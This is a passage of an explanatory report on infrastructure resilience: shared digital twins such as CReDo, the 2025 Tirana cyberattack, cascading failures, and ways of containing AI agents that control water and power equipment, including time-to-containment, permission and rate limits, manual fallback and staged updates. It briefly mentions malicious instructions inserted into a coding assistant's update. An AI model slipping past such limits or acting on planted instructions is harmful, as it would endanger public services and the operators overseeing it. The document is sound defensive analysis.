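- BT's mobile network was missing because data on its links were not available.
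- The flood map gives an extreme depth for each point separately, so it can show two places under water together that no single flood would reach.

The benefit also looks smaller as a yearly average. The flood has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, so the extra £2.2 million is worth about £4,400 a year. The defences would also help in milder floods, which the test did not count.

| System | Sectors it joins | What it does across sectors |
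|---|---|---|
| Rio's operations centre | Emergency services, drainage, lighting, transport, utilities | Shows data and sets alert levels |
| Hangzhou's City Brain | Traffic, public safety, health and other city services | Shows data and issues alerts; commands only to traffic lights |
| Singapore's national twin | Land, buildings and public agencies' assets | Shows data |
| CReDo | Electricity, water and telecommunications | Recommends where to invest |

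None of the four is known to send commands to equipment in two sectors. Elisa's battery software, which trades the charge in phone masts' batteries on the electricity market, comes closer to control coupling than any of them.

### Cascades that a shared view could have shown

Connected Places Catapult's *Unlocking climate resilience through connected digital twins* argues that managing infrastructure sectors separately leaves British operators reacting to crises they could have prevented. The Catapult leads CReDo and has an interest in this conclusion, but past failures support it. In Baltimore in 2001, firefighters did not know that a fire in a rail tunnel threatened a large water main, and a shared map of buried pipes would have shown them the danger. In Texas in 2021, utilities cut power to gas facilities that their power stations needed, partly because those facilities were missing from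 a list. In Ohio in 2003, the regional coordinator's model of the grid failed because nobody had told the coordinator about one line.

In all three cases, showing people the right information would have been enough. None required the fire service to operate the water main or the gas company to operate the grid. Much of the benefit of connecting sectors may therefore be available at the lowest level, where there is no control coupling.

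A shared view can also reveal feedback. *CReDO+*, from DAFNI, the research platform that hosts the current version, describes a pumping station that loses power. Local roads flood, and engineers then have trouble driving to the station to fix it. The water company's own screens would show the stopped pump but perhaps not the flooded roads.

CReDo cannot yet give such a warning in real time because, as of October 2026, it had no live data. For now, it helps companies decide what to build. The project is adding extreme heat and partial failures, such as equipment that has begun to degrade, and lists live data as a possibility for a later project.

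Nobody has measured how many cascades any of these systems has prevented, and the estimates of CReDo's value are all projections. Digital Twin Hub's *Identifying the expected impacts of CReDo report* gives £81 million to £186 million for the UK up to 2050, but it uses synthetic data, covers only surface flooding and says that robust estimates were not yet possible. The Energy Networks Association's record of the current project gives £4.4 billion for Great Britain up to 2080. The two estimates do not contradict each other, because the second covers a longer period and was scaled up from a pilot that also included extreme heat.

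The association's breakdown helps explain why companies did not build such a system by themselves. Of £887 million in projected benefits to society in UK Power Networks' region, £638 million would come from fewer interruptions to water and telecommunications. The electricity company would have to do much of the work, but most of the benefit would go to other companies' customers.

Operators have another reason to hold back. In *Enhanced Resilience of Interdependent Critical Infrastructure*, Frizzell, Rainbird and colleagues found that infrastructure owners in a European project mainly feared that sharing data would expose their weak points. A map of every site whose loss would start a cascade would also show attackers what to target. CReDo therefore keeps the data on separate, encrypted hardware and lets a company see that a neighbour's failure would reach it without showing the details of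 the neighbour's equipment. But this also prevents the company from noticing errors in its neighbour's data.

### What failed in Tirana

On 20 June 2025, hackers attacked the systems of Tirana's municipality. Homeland Justice, a group the United States links to Iran, claimed responsibility. David Smith, a consultant at BAE Systems Digital Intelligence who helped with the response, gives the fullest account of the effects in *The Real-Life Impact of Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026). Smith reports problems in four services that all relied on the municipality's systems.

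| Service | What Smith reports | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Officers outside the municipality building lost the public wifi they were using to coordinate | None from officials |
| Traffic | Cameras went offline, so nobody could see where congestion was building | Local media reported disruption to transport services |
| Water | Residents could not pay their bills | None for 2025, but a 2022 attack interrupted online payment of Tirana's water bills |
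| Kindergartens | Registration stopped during a two-week window for applications | The acting mayor confirmed that the application system was offline |

The last row is the best supported, since Euronews Albania's *Cyberattack on Tirana Municipality, Ristani* prints the acting mayor's statement and The Record's *Iran-linked cyberattack reportedly disrupts public services in Albania's capital* also mentions kindergarten enrolment. The police and water details for 2025 rest on Smith alone. Smith was there, but parts of the account conflict with other evidence. Smith dates the attack to the night US forces struck Iran, but Albania's cyber authority had already confirmed it on 20 June, before those strikes. Smith describes significant data loss, while the acting mayor said no data had been lost. Smith also blames Heathrow's closure in March 2025 on its baggage system, although the airport had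 lost power.

In Politiko's *The warned cyberattack on Tirana Municipality brings back security concerns*, the head of the cyber authority says the attack took down more than 50 services and over 2,726 computers, and that 22 services were soon working again. The authority had found three weak points the previous November and told the municipality, which did not fix them. The acting mayor pointed out that the law did not class the municipality's platform as critical infrastructure, so the authority did not supervise it directly. A system that several services depend on can therefore fall outside the rules that protect those services.

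Short accounts of the incident make it sound worse than it was. Water bills went unpaid and cameras failed, but there are no reports that the water supply stopped or that traffic lights failed. The traffic lights could have been affected, because Tirana's municipal traffic centre manages 74 junctions with signals as well as 67 cameras, according to a municipal procurement document.

Most of this was a common-mode failure. One attack disabled several services because they shared a network, and the loss of the cameras did not cause the loss of the kindergarten forms. The police were affected through a service dependency, since they had come to rely on the city's public wifi. No AI was involved, and no software was controlling two sectors.

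Precautions can widen such an outage. Hackers who began wiping Albanian government systems in July 2022 damaged about 10% of them, according to slides published by the Council of Europe, but officials isolated every system to stop the damage from spreading. After almost four weeks, the Albanian Government announced that 1,214 of its 1,225 online services were available, and listed payment of Tirana's water bills among those restored. Rio's city government also took its online services down as a precaution after an attack on 15 August 2022. Ten days later the tax department's systems were still down, and Prefeitura do Rio's *Decreto Rio nº 51330* (2022) suspended tax deadlines until they returned. An operations centre that shares a network with the rest of the city government might have to close during an emergency it is meant to manage.

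### Losing the second opinion

The more reliable a shared system is, the less practice its users get working without it. A system that is available 99.9% of the time is down for under nine hours a year. If five crews share the shifts, they would average less than two hours of practice each per year, and some would get none. Direct evidence from operations centres is lacking, but in 2003 FirstEnergy's staff were so used to their alarms that they took silence to mean the grid was healthy.

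Separate records also help people find errors. When a water company and a fire service each keep their own map of hydrants, both maps contain mistakes, but seldom the same ones. If the maps differ, somebody telephones to check. American Electric Power could question the state of FirstEnergy's lines in 2003 because it had its own readings.

Even a very accurate twin will have some mistakes. Suppose a city has 10,000 water valves that crews turn by hand, each valve changes position twice a year, and a change takes a day on average to reach the twin. At any moment the twin will show about 55 valves in the wrong position. More than 99% of valves will be shown correctly, but the errors will be concentrated where crews are working on the pipes, which is also where the supply is most fragile.

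### A valve that is not open

For example, a repair crew might close one of those 55 valves in the morning, shutting off the water main under North Street, and plan to file the change at the end of the shift. That afternoon, a warehouse catches fire while the city's twin still shows the valve as open. The twin recommends that the fire service use the hydrant on North Street and, at the same time, that the water company support the firefighters by diverting water from the South Street main to North Street, and both accept.

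The North Street hydrant is dry. The fire engine carries 1,800 litres and its hose uses 600 litres a minute, so the crew has three minutes of water. Connecting to the North Street hydrant takes two minutes, and moving the hose to South Street takes another four. But the pressure in South Street is now too low, and the water company needs ten minutes after the crew calls to undo the diversion.

| Who acts on the wrong valve position | North Street hydrant | South Street hydrant | Time without water |
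|---|---|---|---|
| Fire service only | Dry | Works | 3 minutes |
| Water company only | Crew knows not to use it | Pressure too low | 9 minutes |
| Both | Dry | Pressure too low | 13 minutes |

The two decisions are a common-mode failure, because both came from one stale record and neither organisation misled the other. The failure at South Street is a propagated failure, because the fire service has an ordinary service dependency on the water company, whose diversion deprives it of water it needs. The incident therefore combines both types of failure, as did the heatwave in which one wrong forecast caused a power cut and left a water tank half empty.

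Updating the twin faster would help, but the water company could still divert water and weaken the backup hydrant the next time any record was wrong. If such diversions were banned during fires, the fire service would still have an inaccurate map.

Checking with each other might not have helped. If the fire service had called to ask whether North Street had water, an operator at the water company would probably have looked at the twin and said yes. A pressure gauge beyond the valve would have shown that the street had no water, and the crew that closed the valve would have said the same.

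The operator had the chance to ask that crew because the twin could only recommend the diversion. If an agent had been able to send the command itself, the water would have left South Street before anyone at the company read the message.

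## Ways to contain failures when control is shared

When one agent or model serves several operators, separate control no longer confines an error to one of them, so they need other barriers. Operators could limit what an agent may do, stay able to run without it, arrange a second supplier, or install updates at different times. Under Premise 5, the remaining barriers will not stop an error in time, so how quickly a barrier acts matters as much as how strong it is.

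### How quickly staff would have to act

Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from unsafe behaviour to containment, which is the point when staff have stopped the agent, switched to a safe mode or handed control to someone else. Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy or speed, but even a fast detector won't shorten this time much if its alerts are often false or staff can't tell how to respond.

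Suppose that at 14:00 an agent wrongly stops the pumps that fill a water tank. A power station takes its cooling water from the tank and must shut down when the tank runs empty at 15:30. The waterworks has 90 minutes to contain the error before it reaches the electricity sector.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice that the tank is not filling | 30 |
| Check that the alert is real | 20 |
| Trace the problem to the agent | 25 |
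| Get permission to disconnect the agent | 20 |
| Disconnect it and restart the pumps | 10 |
| Confirm that the tank is filling | 5 |
| Total | 110 |

The waterworks is 20 minutes too late. A detector that raised the alert after one minute would cut the total to 81 minutes, which is just in time. But if the detector raised false alarms, and staff needed 35 minutes instead of 20 to find the real one, the total would be 96 minutes and the power station would still shut down. Letting the shift supervisor disconnect the agent without asking anyone would save 20 minutes at almost no cost, leaving 14 minutes to spare even with the false alarms.

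The waterworks has those 90 minutes only because the tank takes that long to empty. If the agent could also close the cooling valve at the power station, a wrong command could take effect there within a second. Nobody can check, trace and approve a command that fast, so a safeguard against control coupling has to be in place before the agent acts. A flaw in a shared model may leave no time to respond, because it can cause errors at the waterworks and the power station at the same moment. Premise 5 is therefore much more convincing for bad commands and shared errors than for lost services.

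### Limits on what an agent may do

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for high-risk actions. An agent gets only the permissions its job requires and reaches equipment through software that mediates its commands. People approve risky actions, and the operator keeps a way to undo them. This is more a proposal than a tested method, since Thapa and colleagues list the design of such systems among six open research problems.

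Zones limit which equipment an agent can reach, and a rate limit restricts how fast it can change that equipment's settings. For example, an operator might let an agent change a pump's speed by at most five percentage points every ten minutes. To stop a pump running at 50%, the agent would need ten changes and at least 90 minutes, which gives staff time to respond. This is too slow when a water main bursts and the pump has to stop at once, so staff and local safety equipment need a faster way to stop it. If the limit applies to each pump separately, an agent that controls 40 pumps could also slow all of them together without exceeding it.

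Approval by a person is slower and costs more. If an agent proposes 600 changes a day and each takes two minutes to review, the operator needs 20 hours of reviewers' time a day or has to exempt most changes from review. Reviewers may not be very reliable either. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2012 review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military, which found that people's oversight gets worse once an automated system has given them an answer. Those studies covered older decision aids, not language models.

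Restoring a setting is easier than reversing its effects. An operator can return a pump to its old speed in a second, but refilling the tank takes hours. Staff also need to know which settings were sound. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, writes that nobody can yet reliably reconstruct what an AI system knew, or how its owner had configured it, when it made a past decision.

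These limits mainly address propagated failures, because they restrict how an agent could pass on an error. When a shared model is wrong, they also cap the damage at each operator, but they don't stop the model from being wrong for all of them. The limits matter most in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems struggle with cascading failures because such events go beyond the assumptions of their training, and that resilience depends on bounded autonomy. This is a reason to tighten an agent's limits in an emergency, even though its owner may want to loosen them to save time.

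### Running without the AI

An operator whose staff can run the plant manually can cope with an outage at a shared supplier and can disconnect an agent it no longer trusts. Manual operation therefore helps against both common-mode and propagated failures.

Containment can start a new failure if nobody can take over the agent's work. The security chiefs whose reports Clinton summarises say that in sectors with physical operations, isolating a compromised component often means interrupting service. If a water company disconnects its agent when nobody is available to run the pumps, it contains the software error but causes a water shortage, which then affects other sectors that depend on water.

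Keeping crews who can start equipment by hand means paying people the company rarely needs, and the savings are hard to see until it needs them. A company might have 24 pumping stations, each with a tank that lasts two hours, and a crew might need 30 minutes to reach a station and start it by hand. If all the stations stop at once, eight crews can restart them in 90 minutes. Four crews would restart only 16 in two hours, and the tanks at the other eight would run dry.

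A monthly drill at one station would go equally well with four crews or eight, so it would not reveal a shortage of crews. To find the shortage, the company would have to rehearse losing the agent at every station at once, which few managers would want to try on a working network. A drill by one company would also not show whether it could get enough contractors if the electricity utility lost the same model on the same day and needed them too.

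A company that has replaced its crews with AI can't rehire them in the two hours before its tanks run dry, even if AI displaces human labour gradually, as Pendleton and colleagues expect.

### A real choice of suppliers

A second model supplier protects best against an outage, because the operator can send its requests to another model. It protects less well against wrong answers, since models from different vendors often make the same mistakes. It does little to stop an agent from passing on a bad command unless the second model checks the first model's commands. The operator also has to pay for two contracts, test its instructions and tools with both models, and repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

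Many operators may also choose the same backup. Suppose three suppliers serve 60%, 25% and 15% of operators. If the largest fails and all its customers switch to the second, that supplier has to handle 85% of the requests, or 3.4 times its normal load. It might fail too, much as overloaded power lines did in 2003. Each operator's plan would be sensible on its own, but the plans would work together only if the second supplier had reserved capacity for them.

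Nobody knows how likely this is. According to Clinton, no mechanism exists to observe how heavily different sectors depend on the same few models, cloud platforms and data sources. Many operators don't choose their model. For example, a small utility that can afford only one pump-control product gets whatever model its vendor picked.

### Updates in stages

If a supplier updates a model for every customer at once, a fault in the new version immediately becomes a common-mode failure. A supplier with 200 infrastructure customers could instead update five of them on day 1, another 45 on day 3 and the remaining 150 on day 10. A fault that appears within a day would then affect five customers, and one that takes four days to appear would affect 50. A fault that appears only in a hard frost could still reach all 200.

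CrowdStrike released its faulty file in 2024 without a staged rollout. ARI describes another bad update, in July 2025, in which an attacker got malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant whose extension had 964,000 installations. The code failed to run only because of a syntax error.

The order in which customers receive an update matters as well as the timing. If the first five include both the electricity utility and the waterworks of one city, a bad update could affect both. To avoid this, the supplier would need to know which customers depend on one another, and operators are reluctant to share that information.

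The main drawback of staging updates is delay. When an update fixes a security flaw, the last 150 customers stay exposed for nine days longer than the first five, and attackers may learn about the flaw from the update. A supplier can shorten the stages for urgent fixes, but then it will catch fewer faults. Staging also doesn't protect against a flaw in a model that everyone already uses.

### Why operators may not do enough by themselves

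Some of the benefit of reserve crews and a second supplier goes to other sectors' customers, as with CReDo's flood defences, so governments have a reason to step in. Pendleton and colleagues address their December 2026 Carnegie study to the federal and state governments as well as to companies. They argue that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against its risks.

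They want operators and governments to apply to AI the practices engineers already use when introducing risky technology into critical systems. They want this work to start now, before AI is so deeply embedded that problems are too expensive to fix, and they believe the current investment boom is strong enough to bear the cost. The long life of industrial equipment supports starting early, since a controller with built-in AI that a utility installs in 2027 could still be running in 2040.

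Kolasky, who co-wrote the study, gives a more specific programme in a separate article. *From Code to Concrete* calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible, so that the failure of one component does not cause a systemwide outage. A map of shared models would fill the gap in knowledge that Clinton describes, and a stress test could show whether several operators' backup plans rely on the same supplier.

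The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, also calls for making resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its 18 recommendations followed four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Some concern using AI to defend control systems, which might speed up containment but would also put more AI inside those systems.

### Supplier rules in finance

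Regulation of shared suppliers is most advanced in finance. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, plan how to leave any supplier that supports an important function, and consider whether they rely too much on one company. European supervisors also decide which suppliers are critical to the financial sector and oversee those directly. They can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes and impose daily penalties on any that refuse to cooperate.

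Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", and its rules took effect in the same month. The Treasury decides which suppliers the regime covers, and the financial regulators then supervise the services those suppliers provide to financial firms.

Both regimes can cover a company that supplies an AI model to many banks, but only if the authorities designate it. The first DORA list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host other companies' models, but no company whose main business is developing models. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies and pressed it to designate AI and cloud providers.

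A waterworks that uses the same model as a bank might benefit if supervisors made the supplier more reliable. But neither regime gives the waterworks any rights or would prevent the supplier from restoring service to its bank customers first. A British bill introduced in November 2025 proposed letting regulators in sectors such as energy and water designate critical suppliers too.

### Near-identical gaps in five sectors

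Clinton argues that policy still relies on "industrial-age distinctions between sectors that AI may obliterate". The evidence comes from an Internet Security Alliance study in which security chiefs in defence, energy, health care, finance and IT reported separately on the problems AI was causing them. The alliance then put the five reports into AI tools, which identified eight areas where all five described "virtually identical" gaps.

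This agreement is less convincing than it sounds because a language model can make two different problems look alike by describing both in general terms. For example, an energy company and a hospital might both complain of weak monitoring when one means sensors on turbines and the other means staff accounts. The five sectors also did not include water or transport. One of the eight findings, that all five sectors favour incentives over uniform mandates, is a preference that companies facing regulation often have.

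Even identical gaps would not show that the sectors are connected. The finding supports common rules more than it supports a common regulator. Clinton reports that agents commonly keep their credentials after their work ends, and a rule requiring operators to cancel them would suit all five sectors. But the consequences of an AI failure differ by sector, and deciding how far an agent may adjust a ventilator or a circuit breaker takes knowledge of hospitals or power grids.

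Several of the gaps directly affect containment. All five sectors said that annual assessments can't keep up with systems that change between reviews. If a supplier updates its model every month, an annual audit covers one version in twelve. Clinton also notes that no government has defined when automated defences may act on their own or who is liable if they do. An operator might be held liable for the interrupted service if it lets software disconnect a faulty agent within a second, or for the damage if it waits for a person to decide.

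### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

ARI proposes that the US president make AI a critical infrastructure sector of its own, alongside the 16 existing ones. The sector would cover model developers, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. A lead agency would coordinate the sector, identify its most important companies and develop security standards with them. The companies would also have to report serious cyber incidents to the government.

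If a shared model misled an electricity utility, the supplier's report could warn a water company before the same flaw affected it. However, the reporting law concerns cyber incidents, so it might not cover a mistake that involved no attacker. Clinton adds that existing legal protections for sharing information predate threats such as poisoned models and malicious agents, and that organisations will not share information they cannot protect.

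In 2024 the government declined to designate two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, as sectors. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate space sector made no sense, and the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. ARI replies that AI has no regulator adequate to its risks and faces distinctive threats, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The officials' point about space could still apply to AI, since ARI's case depends on how many sectors already use AI.

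CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reports that ARI wants CISA to lead, partly because CISA already manages eight sectors. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that the most advanced models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector such as IT. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would be in charge.

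Much of what designation brings is help, such as free incident response and threat intelligence. It would not by itself make a water company keep its crews or an AI supplier stagger its updates. The standards ARI proposes could require staggered updates, but they would apply to AI companies, so they would not cover crews, which are up to the water company and its regulator.

### When safeguards become shared points of failure

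Central rules can worsen the dependence on a few AI models that they are supposed to reduce. If a regulator approved only a few models for use in infrastructure, operators would rely on those models even more. Rules that are hard to meet could have the same effect, even if they did not name any product. Clinton warns that requirements written for large companies can push essential smaller providers out of a market, which increases concentration.

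Suppose an agency had a central off switch that could disconnect a model from all 200 operators that use it. This would contain a dangerous version within seconds. But if the switch had a 1% chance each year of going off by mistake or through an attack, all 200 operators would lose the model together about once a century. If each operator had its own switch with the same 1% chance, there would be about two false shutdowns a year, each affecting one operator. The same number of operators would lose the model in an average year in both cases, but neighbours could help an affected operator only in the second.

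Governments can avoid some of this by requiring a result and letting operators choose the method. A regulator could require every waterworks to show that it can return to manual control before its tanks run dry. One company might keep more crews and another build a bigger tank, so a single mistake would be less likely to make both fail. An agency could also collect incident reports and warn operators without being able to send commands to their equipment, though its records would be valuable to an attacker.

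Such rules need assessors who can tell whether an operator's method works, and Clinton says there are not yet enough independent ones. If a few firms checked every operator with the same checklist, and perhaps the same AI tool, a weakness they missed in one sector would probably go unnoticed in the others.
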